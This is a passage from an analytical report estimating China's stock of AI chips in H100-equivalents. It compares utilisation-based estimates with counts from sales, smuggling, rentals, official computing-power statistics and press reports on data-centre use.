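All nine results share the mismatch in Corvino's last step: the 558,000 includes idle chips, but Corvino defines the whole-fleet rate as the share of chips "doing anything". The 271,000 chips that are busy on average make up 49% of the 558,000, so:

busy share of the stock = deployed share of the stock × 49%

The estimated stock is 1.4 million H100e if 20% is the busy share, with 41% of the chips deployed, and 2.8 million if 20% is the deployed share. The choice of meaning changes the result by a factor of 2.1 at any percentage, slightly more than moving the rate from 20% to 10% does.

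Under Corvino's own definition, the serving rate also drops out of the calculation, because the analyst divides 271,000 busy chips by the busy share and doesn't need to know how many of the others are idle in a serving cluster and how many are in a warehouse. Corvino's range of 10 to 30% would then give 0.9 to 2.7 million H100e. Even the 2.7 million from his lowest rate would be slightly below his published central estimate.

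The table has the same problem. Its lowest stock estimate, 1.6 million chips, implies that 17% of chips are busy, and its highest implies that less than 4% are. None of the nine combinations reaches the 20% that Corvino considers most likely.

The more charitable reading is that he meant the share of chips that were deployed. Most of his reasons for choosing so low a rate fit this reading, since the 558,000 excludes chips in transit, starting up or in reserve. His arithmetic is then sound. The problem is that this implies four-fifths of China's chips, about 2.2 million H100e, were out of service in spring 2026.

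### Could four-fifths of the chips be out of service?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million of these (80%) were running at that date, compared with about 12 million (60%) if they take six months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies similar delays to individual companies and estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at that date.

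These percentages are also largely assumptions. Epoch AI derived them from an assumed delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, and says detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. One of its few reference points is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, which said in 2025 that installation took about three months and later that it took only weeks. Delays can also be much longer than usual, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months.

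Still, the delay would have to be very long to leave only 20% of chips deployed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the stock triples every year, the share deployed falls to 20% only if every chip sits unused for almost 18 months after it arrives. If the stock doubles every year, the delay has to be 2.3 years. A share as low as 20% is even harder to reach if delays vary from chip to chip. For example, if companies deploy a third of their chips on arrival, at least a third of the stock is deployed, however long the rest are delayed.

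If China's deployed share were between 60% and 80%, like the world's, Corvino's workloads would require a stock of only 0.7 to 0.9 million H100e. That would be too low to match Zakaria's separate chip count, which found about 1.8 million even excluding chips rented abroad. Either Corvino has underestimated the workloads, which his low token counts make likely, or China has far more idle hardware than other countries.

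China may be different. Epoch AI argues that companies will not keep buying chips they cannot install, because doing so eventually becomes irrational or unaffordable. But it accepts that they may do so for a while to secure future supply, and Chinese companies have had unusual cause to worry about supply. Liu reports in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 and hoarded them because it feared the US government would cut off its supply. Chinese regulators then barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, which left it with chips it could not use. Liu's sources were ByteDance employees and people with knowledge of its purchases.

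In late 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that a larger stockpile, of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips, was in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the stockpile comes to about 600,000 H100e, more than all the chips Corvino thinks China needs for its workloads.

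The Hong Kong chips can't account for the 20% figure, though. Zakaria's ChinaTalk count of 2.8 million left out pending H200 orders, and it is unclear whether Chinese companies already owned those chips. Even if they did, adding 600,000 stored chips to the stock would only lower the deployed share from 75% to 62%, assuming 2.1 million of the 2.8 million were deployed.

Prices also suggest that usable chips were scarce. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would have little reason to pay that if most of their existing chips were idle and could do the same work. However, the idle chips could be ones that regulators have barred from new data centres, or weaker models unsuited to training.

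Rented chips also make it harder to use Zakaria's total to support Corvino's. Companies generally rent chips that are ready to use. If all the chips in Zakaria's lowest estimate for remote access, 0.6 million H100e, were already running, they would exceed the 558,000 deployed chips in Corvino's calculation before counting any chips inside China. Some of the foreign projects may have been unfinished, but the match between the two totals of 2.8 million is not evidence that only a fifth of the chips were deployed.

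To support the 20% directly, an analyst would need to know how many chips the same companies had bought and how many they had switched on by the same date, both in H100e. Sales records provide only the first figure. The second would have to come from the companies' inventories or from a survey of data centres that recorded which machines had power. Such a survey would need to cover ByteDance and the other large buyers, because they very probably hold most of the 2.2 million missing H100e. It would also have to record why chips were out of service, because chips awaiting a grid connection might be running within months, while chips that regulators have barred could stay idle for years.

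## Counting chips from sales, smuggling reports and official statistics

Nobody has published such a survey. The usual check on a demand-side figure is therefore a supply-side one, which is a sum:

chip stock = chips bought abroad + chips smuggled in + chips made at home − chips retired or broken

Some counts also add chips rented abroad.

The sum contains no utilisation rate, so it avoids the main problem with Corvino's estimate. But it still relies on assumptions about installation, because analysts count chips at different stages. They count an Nvidia chip when Nvidia books the sale, and a Huawei chip when they believe Huawei has made it. They count a smuggled chip when it goes missing abroad or turns up on the Chinese grey market, and a rented chip when a foreign data centre has it or plans to buy it. They usually set the last term, for retired and broken chips, to zero.

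### ChinaTalk's four categories

Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk has four parts, each with its own 90% range.

| Category | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' revenue |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | Press investigations, an indictment, a simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Shipment estimates, company reports |
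| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Tender documents, press reports, a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

H20s make up almost half of the legal purchases and H800s a quarter. Huawei's chips account for 701,000 H100e of the Chinese-made total. Nine other companies share the remaining 204,000, and the shipment figures for several of the smaller ones stop in mid-2025. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so weak that they equal only 70,500 H100e.

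To estimate the rented chips, Zakaria listed the foreign clusters that reports and tender documents link to Chinese companies, gave each a range of possible sizes, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. He also asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies based in China, but none would tell him.

His range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). This would be right if all four errors always went in the same direction. If they were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Two of them may even offset each other, since a chip that a broker has moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen can no longer be rented in Malaysia.

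### From revenue to chips

Most of Zakaria's figures for legal purchases and for Huawei come from Epoch AI, which estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by average price. The H20 is a simple case. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the American government stopped the trade in April 2025, at around $12,000 each:

$18 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.5 million chips

The analyst has to estimate the chip price here, just as they have to estimate the utilisation rate in a demand-side estimate, and any error directly affects the result. But journalists and market analysts report chip prices. Epoch AI's range for the H20 in 2024 is $10,000 to $15,000, a factor of 1.5, whereas Corvino's range for whole-fleet utilisation spans a factor of three.

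Outsiders can also test the method against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for the H100's generation, about 8% too high, and 2.5 million for Blackwells, about 15% too low.

No such test exists for Huawei, which accounts for the largest share of China's own production. Epoch AI uses market analysts' figures to estimate Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. It assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but concedes that this may be wrong. Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, which left 8% unsold. If the same share of Huawei's 2025 output went unsold, about 42,000 H100e would have been in its own warehouses.

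The evidence is even thinner for the smaller makers. Zakaria credits Cambricon with 170,000 AI chips, a quarter more than the 135,000 that Epoch AI derives from the company's annual reports. Epoch AI leaves out the other eight companies, which lowers its estimate by about 160,000 H100e relative to Zakaria's.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips sold worldwide among their owners and attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. That is roughly 1.1 million H100e out of about 20 million: some 400,000 from Nvidia, 710,000 from Huawei and a little from AMD. The estimate covers sales since 2022 and excludes smuggled and rented chips.

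### Smuggled chips

Zakaria's smuggling figure combines two years. For 2024 he used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He counted each as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were the weaker A100s. With CNAS's mix of chips, the 2024 figure would be nearer 100,000 H100e.

For 2025 he ran a simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range thousands of times and looks at the spread of the results. The simulation gave an estimate of 240,000 H100e. He raised this to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over a plot to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

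Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate, using two approaches. It puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI listed twelve cases of chips that investigators or journalists say went missing or were on their way to China. The cases add up to 282,000 H100e, and two of them, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave an estimate of 530,000 H100e.

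On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman and reached 700,000 chips. The final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations.

The export-side calculation divides by the share of smuggling that is detected, which is even less certain than Corvino's divisor. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect about 25% of smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases the figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also notes that averaging the two simulations narrows the final range. That range is too narrow if both simulations share the same errors, which they could because five of the twelve cases appear in both.

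Juniewicz compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. If the servers held AI chips, this separate evidence makes the low end of Epoch AI's range less likely.

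Adding 660,000 smuggled chips to the 1.1 million that Epoch AI counts as sold gives about 1.8 million H100e. Zakaria's total without rented chips is also 1.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because Zakaria took his Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both smuggling estimates build on the one from CNAS.

### Counts from late 2026

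Epoch AI has since used customs records instead. Nearly all advanced AI chips made outside China pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and customs records show where they go next. The result, published in October 2026 and summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China's share is 18% by number of chips, which is higher because China depends on less powerful chips.

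The 10% share is about twice the earlier ownership share. Smuggling accounts for most of the gap, since Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world total. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million, slightly more than the 1.8 million from the other method.

Totals for the autumn of 2026 are higher but differ more. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million is rented. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, and forecasts 2.8 million for rented chips alone at the end of that year. ChinaTalk's new model implies a total of around 6 million. Without rented chips, the two estimates for 2026 are 3.6 million and about 4.8 million.

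The November article in ChinaTalk also raises doubts about whether all the rented chips in the April count were running. It reports that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting these from the 1.2 million in the rented pool leaves only about 0.5 million at the start of the year, but Zakaria counted 1.0 million in April. Unless the new model defines the pool more narrowly, he probably included clusters that were still under construction. With 0.5 million rented chips, his total would have been 2.3 million.

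### The official totals

Chinese agencies publish a national total for what they call intelligent computing power, meaning computing power for AI. The figure most often quoted is 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025 (a PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second). A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out that it appears in a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, the agency behind the token counts, from March 2026. The agency repeated it in June in its annual *Digital China Development Report*, and there it specified 16-bit operations (FP16), as 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua. An H100 performs 0.989 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so:

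1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The industry ministry has issued newer totals in EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* reported the figure for March 2026, Lin and Zhang's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported the June figure, and 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reported the September figure. The June and September figures came with annual growth rates of 177% and 146%, which give the 2025 values in the table.

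| End of | Official total, EFLOPS | Million H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 (derived) | 0.8 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (derived) | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 |

Only the December figure came with a stated precision. If officials added up 8-bit speeds, every conversion to H100e would halve, and September's total would be 1.3 million. The same would happen if data centres reported the "sparse" peaks in Nvidia's brochures, which are twice the dense ones. The numbers rise steadily enough through 2026 to suggest that the ministry uses the same precision as the National Data Administration, but this is an inference.

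The figure for March also led to speculation that China had a hidden pool of computing power, because it was over 6,000 times the total for Chinese machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Most of that gap arises because the TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips are far slower, and because China has stopped submitting details of its best machines, as the computer scientist Jack Dongarra told the *South China Morning Post*.

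It is also unclear which machines the totals cover. In December 2025 the National Data Administration said that its national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS and assign work to 96,000 PFLOPS (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). These figures are 54% and 6% of that month's total. The agency must have used something other than its own monitoring to count the other 46%, perhaps operators' reports or estimates. The total could include smuggled chips, since Chinese law does not forbid selling them, but no agency has said that it does.

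The official total grew suspiciously fast in late 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) put it at 780,000 PFLOPS in August, and Xinhua's figure for the end of December was twice that. Even counting from June, the increase was 0.8 million H100e in six months. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling and Huawei's production together supplied China with about 1.0 million in the whole of 2025. Chinese data centres may have installed a backlog of chips that autumn, or officials may have begun to count sites they had missed.

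The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, 87.9% more than the year before, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official number. The official total passed their 2026 projection in September.

State researchers also give China a much larger share of the world's computing power than Epoch AI does. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted 782 EFLOPS in China in June 2025 out of 3,846 worldwide, or 20%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026). The shares differ mostly because the academy's count for other countries is lower. Converted at 16-bit precision, its world total is 3.9 million H100e, about a third of what Epoch AI's figures imply for that date. Its figure for China, 0.8 million H100e,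 is not especially high.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both estimate that there were 1.8 million chips in China at the end of 2025, while the government's figure is 1.6 million. The official figure is the most useful check on the other two because it does not depend on Nvidia's revenue or on guesses about smuggling.

The official total also bears on whether four-fifths of China's chips could have been out of service. A statistic on computing capacity would normally cover chips installed in data centres, not those in storage. If so, 1.6 million of about 1.8 million chips were installed, or nearly 90%. Even if smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range and the stock were 2.7 million, the installed share would be about 60%. Officials may have counted machines without power or software, and the total may not refer to 16-bit performance. But the installed share could be as low as 20% only if the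 official total were too high by a factor of three to five.

### Chips sold but not running

Cumulative sales differ from the installed base partly because Nvidia records sales before the chips reach their final owners. It books revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, often a company such as Dell that builds the chips into servers. Epoch AI does not correct for the time between assembly and delivery, though it excludes Nvidia's own unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

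A count of delivered chips also includes some that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates from CoreWeave's published information about its data centres that the company owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 781,000 of them, or 92%. This is probably close to the best case, since CoreWeave earns nothing from a chip until someone can rent it. The 92% depends partly on Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave receives chips about five weeks before switching them on.

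Announcements are a poorer guide than sales. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, by Air Street Press (2026), therefore sorts Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced, and credits each chip to its owner or operator to avoid counting it again under a tenant. Chips in the "installing" group count towards the stock if they have arrived, but not yet towards the installed base, while announced chips count towards neither.

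Distinguishing current from planned capacity matters a good deal for China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, satellite images and company disclosures suggest that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. An analyst who used the planned figure would overstate the site's current capacity by 74%.

Some planned chips never arrive. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the American government for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but officials returned the applications without acting on them. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

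Chip retirement is starting to matter more. The chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the American government banned the H800 in October 2023 come to about 218,000 H100e, or 12% of Zakaria's count without rentals. Nearly all of these were retired by the end of 2026 if chips last three years, but only the oldest were if chips last six. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, because Nvidia will not service them and other engineers may not be able to repair every fault.

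### What the counts imply about utilisation

With a chip count in hand, an analyst can turn the identity round and calculate the utilisation rate instead of assuming it:

whole-fleet utilisation = average work ÷ chip stock

Corvino's workloads keep an average of 271,000 H100e busy and would need 558,000 deployed. The table compares both with each count.

| Count | Stock, H100e | Share busy | Share deployed |
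|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | 2.8 million | 10% | 20% |
| ChinaTalk or Epoch AI, without rented chips | 1.8 million | 15% | 31% |
| Official total, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 17% | 35% |
| Epoch AI, without rented or smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 25% | 50% |

These rates are only as accurate as the workload estimate. Corvino's token counts are low, so it is quite possible that Chinese organisations did twice as much computing as he estimated. In that case, utilisation of the official 1.6 million chips would be 34% instead of 17%.

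The rates in the lower three rows are also too high if some of Corvino's workloads run on rented chips abroad. If a third of the work ran abroad, the 17% rate would fall to 11%.

### The agreement at 2.8 million

ChinaTalk later wrote that its two estimates had converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. But the demand-side estimate depended on the utilisation rate Corvino chose, and his range for that rate was 10 to 30%. A rate of 31% would have given the low end of Zakaria's range, 1.8 million, and a rate of 12% would have given the high end, 4.8 million. Corvino could therefore have matched almost any total that Zakaria thought likely without changing his workload estimates.

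The close match between Corvino's result and Zakaria's total adds little evidence. If Corvino had picked a rate at random between 10% and 30%, his result would have fallen within 10% of Zakaria's total about one time in five. He chose a rate in the middle of that range, which made a match more likely because Zakaria's total is also near the middle of the possible results.

Neither man saw the other's number in time to adjust his own, but the two estimates may still share a source. Some of the people whose opinions informed the 20% utilisation rate in ChinaTalk may have based their view on a comparison of what Chinese companies seemed to be doing with how many chips they were thought to own. In that case the chip count had already influenced the rate, and dividing by the rate would tend to reproduce the chip count.

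Corvino's 20% utilisation rate does not cover rented chips. Without them, his estimate of 2.8 million chips compares with 1.8 million. He could have reached 1.8 million only by using a rate of 31%, which is just outside his range, or by dividing the number of busy chips, as his definition requires, by a rate of 15%.

So the agreement suggests only that neither writer was wrong by a factor of ten. The supply count is better founded than the demand-side estimate, especially for chips inside China, where the official total gives it some separate support. A demand-side estimate could test that count only if its utilisation rate came from evidence about how Chinese data centres run, gathered by someone who did not start from the number of chips.

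## What Chinese statistics and press reports say about the use of AI data centres

Chinese officials, companies and journalists have published at least ten figures on how busy the country's data centres are, ranging from under 5% to over 80%. Much of the spread comes from counting different things, and some of the best-known figures have little to do with AI chips.

The lowest utilisation figure, from 2024, is less than 5% for privately held servers. Che's *Tech war* attributes it to the State Information Centre, a body affiliated with China's state planning agency. The figure covers only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every server. A server's CPUs can be nearly idle while its AI chips run at full load, so the figure doesn't show how heavily AI chips are used. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cited a Chinese press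 estimate that "privatized computing resources" generally run at no more than 5%. This is probably the same statistic with the word "CPU" omitted.

In July 2025 four unnamed sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30%. They did not say how this was measured, so the figure could be the share of racks filled, machines rented or machines in use. The story was about centres backed by local governments, which leaves out most of what the large technology companies run. It is unclear how many of these centres held AI chips. An official quoted in the same story said the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. However, *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that only about 500 AI computing centres were operating in June 2026, so most of the 7,000 are probably ordinary data centres.

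### Card-hours, company estimates and racks

The figures that come closest to measuring the use of AI chips are in card-hours, where one card-hour is one AI chip available, or in use, for one hour. 赛格大道 cites the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, as reporting that 3.8 billion card-hours were supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion, or 37%, were used. For the first half of 2024, ChinaTalk reported an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost that 1.7 billion were supplied and 560 million, or about 33%, were used.

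These totals are too small to cover the whole fleet:

3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 434,000 chips available all year

Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024, according to IDC data in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). The 434,000 would be about 16% of that year's purchases. The count probably covers centres that offer computing power to outside customers and omits chips that companies such as ByteDance run for themselves. The 37% may also be an allocation rate, which counts a card-hour as "used" if a customer has paid for it, whether or not the chip was working.

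Inspur's research institute puts average utilisation at AI centres at about 30%. In June 2026 Xia Lixue, head of the computing company Infinigence, told the *China Securities Journal* that the average was below 60%. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told the same newspaper that, apart from foundation model developers, most customers struggle to get above 20% utilisation from their GPUs (AI chips) in any single application. Both men's companies sell ways to make better use of idle chips, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise how many chips are idle. Fang's figure describes individual customers, and a cloud provider that shares chips among several customers could achieve much higher utilisation.

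Utilisation differs widely between sites. 赛格大道 describes an unnamed AI park in western China where utilisation over the year was below 50% and less than 20% of the racks were filled in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. CAICT reports utilisation above 80% at an AI centre in the port city of Ningbo, and a "fill rate" above 80% within three months at one in Lichuan, a small inland city. CAICT presents both as successes, so they are unlikely to be typical.

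The newest national figure is a rack occupancy rate of 71.4% at the end of June 2026. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* cites it from *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's training school. A year earlier, CAICT counted 10.85 million standard racks in China's computing centres, including centres with ordinary servers. A rack can also be occupied while its servers are little used.

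| Figure | What it describes | Origin and date | AI chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | CPUs in privately held servers | State Information Centre, 2024 | No |
| 33% | Card-hours used, as a share of those supplied | TMTPost, first half of 2024 | Yes, but only part of the fleet |
| 20–30% | Undefined utilisation, mainly of local state-backed centres | Four sources of Reuters, July 2025 | Some, share unknown |
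| 37% | Card-hours used, as a share of those supplied | CAICT, for 2025 | Yes, but only part of the fleet |
| About 30% | Average for AI centres, no method given | Inspur's institute, cited in September 2026 | Yes |
| Under 60% | Average for AI centres, no method given | Xia, June 2026 | Yes |
| Under 20% | Most customers' GPUs in a single application | Fang, June 2026 | Yes |
| Under 50% | One western AI park over a year | 赛格大道, September 2026 | Yes, at one site |
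| Over 80% | Two AI centres | CAICT, November 2025 | Yes, at two sites |
| 71.4% | Racks nationwide | *Study Times*, end of June 2026 | Racks of every kind |

None of these figures measures utilisation across the whole fleet. Even the card-hour figures leave out chips in warehouses and count a weak chip the same as a strong one.

An analyst who used the 37% rate anyway would also have to adjust it for chips that are not installed. If 90% of the stock is installed, as the official capacity total suggests, 37% of installed chips is about 33% of the stock. Dividing Corvino's 271,000 busy H100e by 33% would give a stock of 0.8 million, half the official total for the end of 2025. The mismatch could come from his low workload estimates, the rate, or both.

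### Idle centres alongside a shortage

While local centres looked for customers, China's largest technology companies complained that they could not get enough chips. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and fell short of its plan. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of GPUs, which he said the company had long been unable to buy. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the *China Securities Journal* in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing power, and that no chipmaker he dealt with could meet demand. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that hardly any card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle.

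These statements are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't reliably show the utilisation rate. Cloud companies like to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. Wu may also have meant that customers had rented nearly all the cards, many of which could still have sat idle overnight.

Local officials had reasons to build AI data centres without customers. 赛格大道 argues that governments judge a project by its investment, racks and peak computing power, while companies care about card-hours and the cost of a million tokens. Chinese authorities and firms issued 458 tenders related to AI computing centres in 2024, and even a county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built centres expecting state bodies to become the customers.

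Many of the resulting centres hold the wrong chips. According to the *Study Times* commentary in The Korea Times, some had bought low- and mid-range chips that could not keep up with the development of large AI models. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames incompatible software and poor scheduling for idle capacity in this part of the market. According to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a company that moves a model from one maker's chips to another's may have to rewrite much of its code. A company whose engineers know only Nvidia's software may therefore not save money by using a cheap local centre full of Chinese chips.

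Other chips are too scattered to work as one cluster and train a large model. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud told the Chinese press about "fake" clusters, whose owners have 10,000 chips in total but keep a few hundred or a few thousand in each of several data centres. These chips could still run small models or fine-tune existing ones (train them further for a particular task). CAICT considers small local centres well suited to both uses.

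Distance from users was another common complaint. The government had set a target of 20 milliseconds for network delay by 2025, and many western centres missed it, according to the project manager who spoke to Reuters. By March 2026, however, delays from every province to the eight national computing hubs were below 20 milliseconds, the *China Securities Journal* reported. Fang added that the yearly rent for a fast line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from perhaps more than 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000. According to CAICT, a chatbot can tolerate a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Distance therefore probably explains less of the idleness at centres in the hubs than it once did, though centres elsewhere may still have slow or expensive connections.

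The share of racks that stood empty in June 2026, 28.6%, overstates the room for new AI chips because some of that space cannot hold AI servers. SemiAnalysis, cited in The Korea Times, found that older data halls designed for low-powered machines were often physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert.

Chinese factories cannot make enough of the chips that the large companies want. 赛格大道 estimates that the main advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can supply about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

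Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports on an industry conference in Shanghai that November, where Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, described three mismatches. The first is that training needs large clusters while serving needs small groups of chips. The second is that capacity is short at busy hours and idle at others, with no time-of-day pricing to move work to the quiet hours. The third is that customers are in places that lack electricity, away from the places where it is cheap.

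Zheng also wants operators to report separately how many chips they have installed in racks, how many they have allocated and how many are doing productive work. This would remove much of the confusion in the published figures.

### Weighting by capacity

Even a set of accurate rates for individual sites would give a poor national rate if an analyst averaged them carelessly. Suppose that large technology companies hold 60% of a country's H100e and keep 60% of it busy, while local centres hold the other 40% and keep 20% of it busy. These shares are invented. The national rate is:

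0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 20% = 44%

Suppose that the fleet is 1 million H100e, with the large companies' share in 10 big sites and the local centres' share in 90 small ones. An analyst who weights every site equally gets a national rate of 24%, because 90% of the sites are local. Weighting every chip equally also gives too low a rate if the local centres have weaker chips. At 0.8 H100e per chip for the large companies and 0.3 for the local centres, the rate is 34%. The table shows the effect on a demand-side estimate that starts from the 440,000 H100e that are busy.

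| Equal weight for each | National rate | Estimated stock, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100e (correct) | 44% | 1.00 million |
| Chip | 34% | 1.28 million |
| Site | 24% | 1.83 million |

Chinese averages are prone to understating how busy the national fleet is. A survey of AI centres will include hundreds of local ones and only a few large companies, so a simple average across centres gives the local ones too much weight. Card-hour counts treat weak and powerful chips alike, so they also understate the fleet's utilisation if the weaker chips are idler, as the reports suggest.

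Spending gives a rough idea of the real weights. ChinaTalk relays figures that the Chinese magazine *Caijing* collected for 2024: over 130 billion yuan of projected capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, 84.5 billion of planned investment in computing by two state telecoms companies, and at least 27.5 billion for local governments' AI centres up to October. The shares are 54%, 35% and 11%, but companies also spend capital on land and buildings, and the figures leave out ByteDance and Huawei.

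*Caijing* found idle clusters mainly at the telecoms companies and the local centres. If both groups kept 20% of their chips busy and the technology companies kept 60% busy, the national rate with these weights would be 41%. If only the local centres were at 20% and the other two groups were at 60%, it would be 55%. With the telecoms companies and local centres at 20% and the technology companies at 60%, the national rate would be as low as 30% only if the technology companies held no more than a quarter of the computing power, which is hard to believe even without counting ByteDance. The 60% is an assumption, though, and if the technology companies kept only 40% of their chips busy, the 41% national rate would fall to 31%.

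The Reuters story's range of 20 to 30% might therefore be right for local centres but much too low for the country as a whole. Corvino's figure of 20% for the whole fleet could still be right if a great many chips were in storage, but the press reports do not support it.

### Old rates and new demand

Most of the published rates describe 2025 or earlier, and Chinese organisations now do far more with AI. Official daily token use grew about 5,000-fold in the two and a half years to June 2026, as Li (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, reported. Official capacity grew by 146%, or a factor of 2.46, in the year to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). What happened to utilisation depends on which grew faster:

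new rate = old rate × (growth factor of work ÷ growth factor of stock)

Suppose the old utilisation rate was 25%, the middle of the range in the Reuters story, and the chip stock grew as fast as official capacity. If the computing work quadrupled, utilisation rose to 41%, and an analyst who still assumed 25% when estimating the stock from the new work would overestimate it by 63%. If the work only doubled, utilisation fell to 20%, and the same analyst would underestimate the stock by 19%.

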